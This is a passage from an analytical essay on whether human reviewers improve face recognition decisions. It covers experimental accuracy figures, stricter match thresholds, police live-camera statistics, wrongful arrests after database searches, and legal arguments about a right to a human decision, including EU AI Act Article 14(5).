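An earlier experiment suggests that the overstatement may not be very large. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, used true matches that had received the highest scores from a commercial algorithm. The 49 people who judged them without seeing an algorithm's answer accepted only 69%. But most of the pairs came from a face matching test designed for people, so they may still have been harder than ordinary border photographs.

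Telling people that the system has declared a match makes them accept more true matches, but also more false ones. When a label read "same person", another group in the experiment by Barragan and colleagues accepted 82% of true matches and 21% of false ones. The unaided group accepted 14% of false matches.

The next table keeps the share of false matches caught at 79% and varies the share of true matches that reviewers reject.

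| True matches rejected | Where the figure comes from | Break-even, errors equally costly | Break-even, false match 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Edakoth and colleagues | 29% | 0.42% |
| 18% | Barragan and colleagues, with a "same person" label | 19% | 0.23% |
| 10% | Low end of ordinary error rates | 11% | 0.13% |
| 7% | Correct answers overturned in the 2024 aid experiment | 8% | 0.09% |
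| 1% | Assumed for very easy photographs | 1.3% | 0.01% |

The third row uses a 10% error rate, the low end of the 10% to 30% range that Carragher and colleagues give for average people on face matching tests. Even at that rate, the veto would add errors in the crowd with 200 wanted people if a wrongful stop and a missed suspect counted equally.

An agency can't move down the table just by telling reviewers to reject a match only when they are sure, because they would discard fewer true matches but also catch fewer false ones. If people's certainty follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true matches and one for false, the volunteers in the strictest band could have cut their wrongful rejections from 33% to 10% only by letting through about half of the false matches. The break-even point would then fall only to about 17%, not to the 11% in the table.

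Better reviewers or clearer photographs could improve both rates. Specialist examiners are good candidates, since in the Australian experiment they picked fewer wrong faces without missing more right ones. A rejection also does less harm if it leads to another check, such as fingerprints, instead of ending the case.

### A reviewer or a stricter threshold?

When reviewers reject 79% of false matches, about a fifth remain. An agency could get the same reduction by using a stricter match threshold. This takes no staff time, but the system then misses more true matches.

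Figures NIST published in 2020 for visa photographs imply that tightening the threshold enough to cut false matches tenfold multiplies missed matches by about 2 to 2.6. A fivefold cut would multiply them by about 1.6 to 1.9. The best current algorithm misses 0.14% of true matches between visa and border photographs, so a fivefold cut would raise its miss rate to between 0.22% and 0.27%. That is about one extra missed match per 1,000 true matches. A reviewer who rejects a third of true matches would add about 330, and an excellent reviewer who rejects one in 100 would add ten.

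The comparison is much closer on harder photographs. The first two rows below use the ratio from visa photographs. The third uses the steeper increase that Dai and colleagues measured after removing people who also appeared in another celebrity collection.

| Photographs | True matches already missed | Extra misses per 1,000 after a fivefold tightening | A reviewer loses fewer true matches only by rejecting less than |
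|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border, best algorithm | 0.14% | about 1 | about 0.1% |
| People passing a police camera | 11% | 66 to 100 | 7% to 11% |
| Celebrities, after removing shared people | 4.5% | about 75 | about 8% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer catches 79% of false matches on all three kinds of photograph, which is doubtful for street footage. The second row is also the least certain because its ratio comes from visa photographs, and because some of the people Mansfield's cameras missed may have been looking away or hidden behind someone else. A stricter threshold wouldn't multiply those misses. It is still plausible that a careful reviewer could do as well as a stricter threshold on street footage but has almost no chance of doing so on good border photographs.

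With clear photographs and a good algorithm, a stricter threshold is a better way than human review to reduce false matches among ordinary strangers. An agency should try it before paying people to check every match, but would still have to measure the effect on its own photographs.

A stricter threshold may also help groups that suffer more false matches. In Grother's example, the false match rate was about 15 times as high for pairs of men born in Ghana as for pairs born in Poland. If the rates fell in proportion, a threshold 15 times as strict would bring the rate for the Ghanaian-born men down to the current rate for the Polish-born men. Judging by the ratio from visa photographs, that threshold would roughly double or triple the missed matches. None of the experiments shows that a human veto would reduce the difference between groups as reliably as a stricter threshold.

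A reviewer is a better remedy than a stricter threshold when true and false matches have similar scores. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of its search images, the software often ranked the right person first but gave a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. A threshold strict enough to exclude the false matches would also exclude the true ones. NIST concluded that a person has to decide such cases. The reviewer may still be wrong, especially if the image is poor, but has some chance of telling a true match from a false one.

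Investigative searches, which use no threshold, also need a reviewer. An agency could instead set a threshold and act only on candidates that score above it, but it would miss the low-scoring true matches that investigators run these searches to find.

Identical twins and clerical errors produce false matches that no reasonable threshold will remove. A reviewer may notice a mole that only one twin has, or see that two records have the same date of birth. Untrained people did worse than a network on photographs of twins, so checking the records may be more useful than looking at the faces again.

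An agency can also tighten the threshold and keep the reviewer, but the reviewer then adds less. Suppose the police make the van's threshold ten times as strict, so that the system sends one false alert instead of ten. In the crowd with 200 wanted people, the system would still send roughly 150 correct alerts, and less than 1% of alerts would be false. That is far below the break-even point of 29%, but still above the break-even point of 0.4% that applies when a false match is weighted 100 times as heavily as a miss. In the crowd with two wanted people, about 40% of alerts would be false, and the veto could still reduce total errors. The remaining false alert would probably show a closer look-alike than most of the nine that the stricter threshold removed, so the officer would also be less likely to catch it.

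## What has human review caught and missed in police use?

Police records suggest that officers at live cameras sort out most known false alerts within minutes, mainly by talking to the flagged person, who is in front of them. Detectives who search a database with a crime scene picture get only a name and a photograph, perhaps of someone who lives far away. Innocent people have spent months in jail after a detective or a witness wrongly confirmed a match from one of these searches.

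### What officers did with live alerts

Alerts from live face recognition used to be mostly wrong. In London's early trials, 80% were false, according to the University of Essex in 2019. The local news site South East Londoner reports that the false share of London's alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure rests on very few alerts because the police deployed the cameras only three times that year, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Garbett is a London Assembly member who wants the police to stop using the technology.

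A veto by the laboratory volunteers described earlier would have reduced total errors only where more than 29% of alerts were false. If wrongful stops and missed suspects count equally, reviewers like them would have helped in 2019, but by 2025 the share of false alerts had fallen so far that they would have done far more harm than good.

Officers behave very differently from those volunteers. The London figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, as described in BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The force has not published a 2026 edition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Manchester figures are totals from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial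 Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), and the Australian figures are the final results in Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The results of a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Known false alerts | Alerts that were right | Right after officers' visual check |
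|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Greater Manchester, Oct 2025 to July 2026 | about 680,000 | 263 | 2 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Western Australia, June to Oct 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 96.9% | unknown |
| British Transport Police, Feb to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% | unknown |

The London figure in the last column assumes that an officer looked at the pictures and dismissed the four false alerts that did not lead to a stop. But some of the people flagged may instead have disappeared into the crowd.

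British Transport Police had the fewest false alerts per face scanned but the worst record per alert, because its cameras found no wanted people. Western Australia's police describe their error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that triggered a wrong alert. Among the alerts officers saw, 3.1% were wrong. The rate was slightly higher in an interim count at about 905,000 faces, when eight of 209 alerts were wrong.

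In London, officers rejected at most four of 2,077 alerts by looking at the pictures, and in Manchester they seem to have rejected none. The Manchester register has a column for false alerts that nobody confirmed by speaking to the person, and every entry is zero. If the force uses the College of Policing's definitions, both of its false alerts were found only after officers had approached someone.

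So real officers almost never veto an alert, which means they can't be making the volunteers' main mistake of discarding a third of correct alerts. But their visual check also catches few false alerts. In London it removed at most four of the ten known false alerts. Officers identified the other six by talking to the people flagged, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* later reported 12 false alerts for 2025, again with no arrests.

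A conversation can establish who someone is when comparing pictures fails to, because it adds new information, such as a name or a bank card. Officers may also reject so few alerts because they can walk over and ask when they are unsure. This means that they stop innocent people, even if only briefly.

### Why nobody checks the rejected alerts

To check whether an officer was right to dismiss an alert, the police would have to stop someone they believe is innocent. They let the person walk on, and nobody learns who it was. Police also soon delete the image. British Transport Police, for instance, does so within 24 hours. London's officers wrongly dismissed at most four wanted people in the year, so this mistake can't have been common there.

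Officers may also accept a false alert and then fail to reach the person. Manchester counts 11 alerts as true although nobody confirmed them. If all 11 were wrong, the share of correct alerts would fall from 99.2% to 95.1%.

Unnoticed errors of this kind may be one reason the London figures look so good. Ten false alerts among three million faces is about one in 300,000, whereas Mansfield's tests implied one in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces. London's watchlists are larger, with nearly 17,000 faces at the first deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). A stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference, because the force now typically uses 0.64, above its minimum of 0.6.

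Garbett reports that in 2025 the London cameras led to 1,130 arrests and to 925 stops after which police took no further action. Most of those 925 stops, which critics sometimes cite, were probably not cases of mistaken identity. London's watchlists include sex offenders under supervision and people subject to court orders, and officers may recognise them correctly but have no reason to arrest them. The Manchester register likewise records "no action" for 59 alerts but counts only two as false. Outsiders can't check how many of the London stops were mistakes, because the police don't have to make a record when they stop and speak to someone.

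Eight of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged were Black. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. The published figures don't include how many of those eight people the officers stopped, so it is unclear whether the human check reduced or increased the imbalance.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Some false alerts get past both the visual check and the conversation. On 23 February 2024, the London system flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after matching him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the summary of judgment in the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him for proof of identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him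 with arrest.

A brother is about as hard a case as a reviewer can get, because officers who look at the man himself see the same family resemblance that caused the software's error. Only other evidence, such as a document or a fingerprint, could settle the question, and the officers did ask for that kind of evidence. But the threat shows how a person the software has wrongly matched can end up having to disprove the match. Western Australia's police tell their officers that an alert alone is not grounds to arrest anyone or use police powers.

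Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court to challenge the policy that the Metropolitan Police had adopted in September 2024, more than six months after the stop. They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough to satisfy human rights law. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported the same day that an appeal was planned.

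The ruling provides little evidence about how well human review works. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* notes that the court examined the general policy, not what happened to Thompson on the street. The judges also stressed that they were not assessing the merits of face recognition as a policing tool.

### Three Americans and the people who checked the match

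When detectives search with a crime-scene image, the person pictured isn't there to answer questions. If the detectives believe the name the software suggests, they may not speak to the suspect until after an arrest.

**Angela Lipps.** In spring 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran a face recognition search on a photograph from a fake ID. According to A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), they used Clearview AI, which holds billions of pictures, many taken from the internet. The West Fargo police chief later said the software had identified a potential suspect "with similar features" to Lipps, as quoted in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026).

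West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo, where a detective made his own comparison of Lipps's driver's licence and social media photographs with pictures of the suspect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people*. West Fargo had searched only with the ID photograph. Early reports said that the police had used the bank's surveillance footage, and Fargo's detectives thought so too. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that their chief admitted the error in March 2026. Even a correct match with the ID photograph would not have shown who was in the bank, because a fraudster can put somebody else's picture on a fake ID.

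US Marshals arrested Lipps at home in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody. According to bank records, she was more than 1,200 miles away when the frauds took place. She says the authorities released her after she spent five minutes explaining this to a detective. The police have not formally cleared her and say they may file charges again. She is suing the city and the detective for $10 million.

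Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software, which flagged Robert Dillon, and the Jacksonville Beach police arrested him. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The authorities later cleared him. In June 2026 he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which argues that the police used the software as a substitute for an investigation.

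**Jalil Richardson.** The same sheriff's office was looking for a man who had sold a stolen car in a grocery store parking lot in April 2025. It ran footage from the parking lot through face recognition software, which flagged Richardson as an "85 percent match". This is a similarity score, not an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. Investigators then showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that no other investigative steps are known. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges.

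The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. The year before, its sheriff had said about Dillon that he would throw out any officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, and that there had better be a lot more evidence. A line-up can seem to meet that requirement.

### Why a line-up around a look-alike proves little

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. A line-up tests a suspicion fairly well if the suspicion began with something other than the suspect's looks, such as a licence plate or a tip, because an innocent suspect will then usually look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. With six pictures, a witness who guesses will pick the innocent suspect only one time in six.

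This reasoning fails when a face recognition search produces the suspect, because the search selects him for looking like the culprit. The ACLU adds in its lawsuit for Dillon that police choose the fillers to resemble the suspect, not the culprit. An innocent look-alike will then often resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does, and a witness with a good memory will pick him for that reason.

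Suppose, using invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect of ordinary appearance one time in six. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.8 (80% divided by 16.7%). If witnesses pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The witness may be sincere and confident either way, and a jury would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

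A detective who compares the photographs has the same problem. The software's suggestion may also sway the detective, as it swayed volunteers in experiments. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an April 2026 ACLU list by Yu and Wessler, names 14 people whom American police arrested after false matches. Tainted line-ups contributed to at least seven of these arrests. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photographs.

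The case of Kimberlee Williams, one of the 14, shows how a single search can look like several pieces of evidence. A bank's investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had made the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar, but all three departments were relying on the same resemblance. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

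### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Bank records and time cards are useful checks on a face match because their errors are close to independent of the algorithm's. A payroll clerk may enter the wrong hours, but is no more likely to do so for someone who looks like a suspect. A detective who compares the same two faces makes many of the same errors as the algorithm, so even a careful look adds little.

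| Check | What it adds to the match | Would an innocent look-alike pass as the culprit? |
|---|---|---|
| Detective compares the photographs | A second opinion on the same faces | Often |
| Witness sees a line-up | A memory of the same face | Often |
| Height, build, tattoos | Details outside the face | Sometimes |
| Bank records, time cards, phone location | Where the person was | Only if they happened to be nearby or left no trace |
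| Fingerprints or DNA from the culprit | A different physical trait | Almost never |

Police had access to some of this evidence before the arrests. Nate Wessler of the ACLU says they had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA in the Lipps case. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, they did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to another man. In other cases, the arrested man's body visibly differed from the suspect's. Michael Oliver of Detroit had tattoos covering both arms, but the suspect in the picture did not. Trevis Williams of New York was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

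A records check can fail, since many innocent people can't prove where they were on an ordinary afternoon a year ago, and a fraudster may create a false alibi by having an accomplice use their bank card. But the check works best where database searches are most dangerous. A nationwide search is likely to find a look-alike far from the crime, and a person who was hundreds of miles away will often have left some trace there.

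A human check can make a search much more accurate if the person spends the time on new evidence. The two Fargo-area police departments, for example, both knew of the match with Lipps. West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, while Fargo's detective compared the photographs and went ahead.

### Detroit's rules

Detroit has turned this distinction into a rule. Its police had arrested Oliver, Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff after false matches. They held Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours in 2023 on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. Since 2019 the department had allowed searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, and had forbidden arrests based on a match alone. These limits did not protect Woodruff, and police can easily satisfy the second by holding a line-up.

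The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024 closed that gap. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* explains that Detroit detectives may no longer base a line-up only on a face recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the lead and a resulting line-up identification. They have to document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor has to review the case. The article proposes that other places test a case by removing the software's suggestion from the file and asking what still connects the person to the crime. Indiana has written a protection similar to Detroit's into state law.

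Detroit's police now rarely use face recognition. They made 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement is probably a main reason for the drop, though searches were already falling before it, and the lawsuits may have made detectives cautious.

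It is harder to say whether the rules made the remaining searches more accurate. The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, but with only 37 searches in two years, we would expect few errors anyway. The numbers also don't show how many crimes Detroit failed to solve because detectives did not search. One member of the city's police board welcomed the decline and said that face recognition should be a last resort, though a victim whose attacker is still free might disagree.

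### Errors that leave no lawsuit

The American cases can't show how often human review fails, because almost all the known ones are failures. They became public because someone went to jail and then found a lawyer or a reporter. If a detective sees that a candidate is the wrong person and closes the file, no arrest or lawsuit follows. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps would have stayed unknown if Fargo had made the same decision.

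The count of failures is incomplete too. By the time of Richardson's release, the ACLU knew of at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019. Wessler believes the true number is much higher, because police often don't tell judges or defence lawyers that they used face recognition. An innocent person may therefore never learn that it led to their arrest.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from 15 cases without knowing how many searches American police made, how many returned a wrong candidate and how many of those a person rejected. British police search their national database more than 25,000 times a month, according to Home Office figures in the Eurasia Review article, but the outcomes are just as unclear. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports the police inspectorate's view that forces don't seem to collect the data needed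 to judge how well the technology works in investigations. The same article describes an audit of London's police by Britain's data protection regulator. The audit's three urgent recommendations all concerned searches of stored images, although live cameras attract most of the controversy.

Records are better for live cameras because officers either approach the person or decide not to within minutes of each alert. To get comparable records for searches, a police force would have to log every candidate a reviewer accepted or rejected, and later add who was in the picture if fingerprints, DNA or a court established it.

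## Should a person decide even if accuracy does not improve?

Suppose a police camera system becomes so accurate that an officer who checks its matches only adds errors. The police could then skip the check and let the system send the nearest patrol to stop whoever it flags. Many people would object even if they accepted the error rates. They would want someone who can explain the stop, listen to the person concerned, take the blame for a mistake and refuse to carry it out.

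These are good reasons for a person to decide what to do about a match, but weaker reasons for a person to judge the match a second time, because an officer comparing two photographs can't hear anyone's side.

### What else a person can do

Lawmakers rarely say why they want a person involved in an automated decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible reasons. A person can correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, answer for it afterwards, slow the system down, or help users deal with the system. Involving a person can also save someone's job, or show that the authorities have done something about automation, whether or not that helps.

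Different roles need different working conditions. An officer who compares faces should probably sit in a quiet room with a large screen, while one who explains stops has to be on the street. Crootof and colleagues complain that nobody can tell whether a person is doing the job if nobody has said what the job is, but they take no position on whether a person should decide.

Reasons matter because people can't dispute an accusation they don't understand. A man flagged by the cameras can't dispute a similarity score of 0.66, but if an officer shows him the watchlist photograph and says its subject is wanted for burglary, he can answer that the picture shows his brother. This works only if the officer gives the real reason. If the officer stopped him because the system flagged him, but then cites the shape of his nose, the officer has made up a justification afterwards.

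The person affected may also know something nobody else does. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she lost the assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. People wrongly flagged by face recognition similarly clear themselves with a bank card or a work record. This is still an argument about accuracy, but the gain comes from talking to the person, not from a second look at the photographs.

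Of the reasons to have a person decide, the power to refuse has the least to do with accuracy. Suppose the cameras correctly identify a man wanted for an unpaid fine while he is carrying an injured child into a hospital. A more accurate algorithm would still flag him, but a sensible officer would let him take the child in first. An officer could also refuse to stop people whom a police chief had put on the watchlist for joining a lawful protest, whereas a fully automatic system would flag them as reliably as anyone else on the list.

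### Is there a right to a human decision?

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of a right to have a person decide. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on this most firmly where the stakes are highest, since there is a good deal of evidence that automation works well in such fields, including health care and transport.

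Huq, a law professor, found no general justification for having a person decide. He rejects accuracy as a justification because machines will often make fewer errors on tasks that both can perform. He also does not think that people have a strong claim to take part in a decision for its own sake. For example, American criminal defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but then the lawyer mostly takes part in their place, and defendants who represent themselves have to follow formal rules they may barely understand.

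Huq is also unconvinced that a human decision is more dignified. An official may be hasty or prejudiced, or may dislike the applicant, and some people would rather not have a powerful stranger go through their failings. As for explanations, he considers human minds roughly as opaque as algorithms, and notes that researchers have built software to explain other software's predictions.

When an officer compares a passer-by's picture with the watchlist and rejects the match, the passer-by never hears of it, so it is hard to see how the check respects anyone's dignity except by being accurate. People do experience the stop, however, and a human officer can make that humiliating or courteous.

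But Huq also holds that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, so he would leave most trials to people. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, go further. They reject the argument that machines must be an improvement on flawed human judgment, on the grounds that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

Under Huq's reasoning, an algorithm could judge whether two photographs show the same man, because that is a question of fact, but it could not order his arrest. The decision to stop him, search him or take him to a police station also depends on how serious the offence is, how sure the police ought to be and what else is happening at the time.

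Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry standards. This right might help some people more than a right to human review, which would only get them another look at their photographs. A man from a group with an unusually high false match rate, such as the Ghanaian-born men in Grother's example, might be able to challenge the threshold.

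Huq has more sympathy for the idea that human involvement makes state power harder to use. If every alert needs an officer, a police force can't act on alerts from every street at once. Whether that is good depends on how the force uses the cameras. But Huq doubts that this amounts to an individual right. A legislature that wanted less surveillance could also limit the cameras directly.

### Do people see human decisions as fairer?

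People probably do see a decision as more legitimate when a person makes it, but the evidence is thin and does not come from face matching. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman, who found that people regarded a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party made a much bigger difference than whether a person or AI decided. If this carries over to face recognition, people may care less about who checks a match than about where the police got the photographs.

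Huq cites 2018 interviews and experiments by Binns and colleagues in which some people thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision about someone based on past data. That objection applies more to predicting future crime than to matching a face, which concerns who somebody is now.

Following public preference can also reduce accuracy. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city dropped the tool in 2018, went back to human decisions, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

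Even if research firmly showed that people prefer human decisions, there would still be a problem. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person's involvement could make a decision appear more legitimate even if that person's explanation is inaccurate. An officer who approved every match might thus increase public trust in the system without correcting any errors.

### When a check mainly reassures

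In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them, and help the responsible agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

Suppose campaigners show that a police system wrongly flags Black people more often than white people, and the force replies that an officer checks every alert. This would be a good answer if officers rejected enough of the extra false alerts to remove the difference. If the force has never measured that, the officer's check only makes the complaint easier to dismiss and reduces the pressure to buy better software or tighten the threshold. Crootof and colleagues also doubt that a human reviewer would do much about police accountability or systemic racism, and say that critics could plausibly call a rule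 requiring one "ethics washing".

Green's argument depends on reviewers being unable to do what the rule expects of them. That is too pessimistic for face matching in general, since untrained volunteers caught most of the commercial algorithms' false matches and London's officers resolved others by talking to people. But those successes came from particular people in particular conditions, and a rule that only requires a check can't guarantee them.

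Human review can prevent many errors and still miss too many to be a good safeguard, as a case from outside face recognition shows. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, sometimes without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably prevented many errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

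Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have to approve both through a democratic process. For instance, a police force would need to show what share of false alerts and what share of true alerts its officers reject. This would be slow, and the first force to try a new system would have little field evidence of its own, but it could test its officers on recorded alerts for which it knew the correct answers.

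Green's proposal would still allow a police force to have officers make the decision for reasons other than accuracy. The force could say that officers are there to explain stops and hear people out, and then show that they do so. But it couldn't cite those officers in response to complaints about accuracy.

### Who takes the blame?

People also want a human to make the decision so that someone is accountable for it. But the blame can fall on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

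One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and the designers had left the operators without the reading they needed.

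An officer beside a camera van could end up in a similar position. Suppose the officer accepts a false alert and the stop goes badly. Investigators will see two enlarged photographs, side by side, that plainly show different men, but the officer saw them for a few seconds on a busy street, after the system had already reported a match. The officer had no say in the software, camera, threshold or watchlist, which determine how many innocent people the system flags.

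Crootof and colleagues suggest a fair test. A person may legitimately be responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The officer by the van has the power to reject the alert but little information and hardly any time. A detective who applies for an arrest warrant a month after a database search has all four. The detective can ask for bank records or find out where the suspect was, and it is reasonable to blame one who does neither. Elish's objection is therefore much stronger against the quick visual check than against the slower decisions that have led to the worst wrongful arrests.

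The people who chose the system and set its threshold can also be held accountable. In the earlier example of a crowd with 200 wanted people, choosing the original threshold over one ten times as strict would mean flagging nine more innocent people to find 28 more suspects. No officer on the street makes a decision of that size. White and colleagues want specialist staff to be accountable for the whole system, including the algorithm and how the organisation divides work between people and software. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar shift in liability law, from the people who operate AI products to those outside the loop.

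This answers Elish, but it also weakens the case for a reviewer. A chief constable can be liable for a fully automatic system, just as a company can be liable for a faulty product, so someone can be held to blame even if no person approves each match. But a large organisation can spread a decision over so many committees that nobody feels responsible for it, and officers might take less care if only their superiors had to answer for a bad stop. It seems best to hold the chief responsible for the expected number of false alerts, and officers responsible for how they treat the people they stop.

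### A check beforehand or an appeal afterwards

An agency could also let the system decide and bring in a person only on appeal, an option Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) discuss in *How AI can learn from the law*. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a right to contest automated decisions can protect dignity, whether or not a person reviews every case.

Compared with a prior check, an appeal concentrates human effort on the doubtful cases and lets the person affected supply new evidence. In an invented example, a licensing office's software matches 1,000 applicants to existing licences under other names, and 20 of the matches are false. If the office spends ten hours of staff time checking all 1,000 matches, each gets 36 seconds.

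Suppose the office instead writes to all 1,000 applicants, and 18 of the 20 innocent ones object, along with 40 of the other 980. The same ten hours now allow about ten minutes for each objection, and 31% of the cases under review are false matches instead of 2%. With that many false matches, even reviewers as error-prone as the volunteers described earlier would correct slightly more errors than they added. The office's reviewers would also have birth certificates and old addresses to check.

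An appeal only works if people know about the decision and can respond before it hurts them. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, went ahead when they didn't reply, and then took their money. American police often don't tell defendants that a face recognition search led to them. And no appeal can give back the months that Angela Lipps spent in custody, so somebody has to check the evidence before an arrest.

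Appeals also can't correct errors that benefit the person matched. An impostor whom a passport gate lets through won't complain, and the passport's real owner may never find out. To catch impostors, a border agency has to rely on the match threshold, other documents or checks at the gate. An appeal is a good substitute for prior review when the mistake is reversible and the victim will notice it, as with a delayed driving licence.

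### What the law asks of the reviewer

Many laws and policies require some human involvement, and Crootof and colleagues cite Green's count of more than forty in the United States alone. They differ in what the person is supposed to do. The table compares two provisions of EU law, Article 14(5) of the AI Act (passed in 2024) and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with two court rulings. The rulings are the English Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in a case brought by Ed Bridges and a federal court's November 2026 ruling in a Kentucky case brought by Alain Vizcay Osorio.

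| | Does it demand accuracy? | Does it demand independence? | Is a person's presence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Sets no level for the reviewers | From the other reviewer, but not from the algorithm | No, two trained people must confirm the match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sets no level | No | No, the person must have real influence |
| Bridges | The police must look into bias in the software | Not at issue | No |
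| Osorio | Sets no level | Yes, an arrest needs more than the match | No |

When a system identifies someone at a distance, Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars anyone from acting on the identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. The rule does not cover verification.

When two reviewers must both confirm a match, either one can veto it. If each rejected 79% of false matches and 33% of true ones, like the volunteers in the test of commercial algorithms, and their errors were independent, only 4% of false matches would survive, but so would only 45% of true ones. The check would reduce total errors only if more than about 37% of alerts were false, up from 29% with one reviewer. Trained staff should do better, and two people looking at the same pictures will share many errors, so the real effect on both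 false and true matches would be smaller. The rule would still remove more false matches but miss more true ones, and it does not pool the two judgments.

The word "separately" requires some independence between the two reviewers. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of them and suggests that having the system automatically log both verifications may be enough. Article 14(5) does not require the agency to hide the algorithm's answer, so both reviewers may start from the same suggestion.

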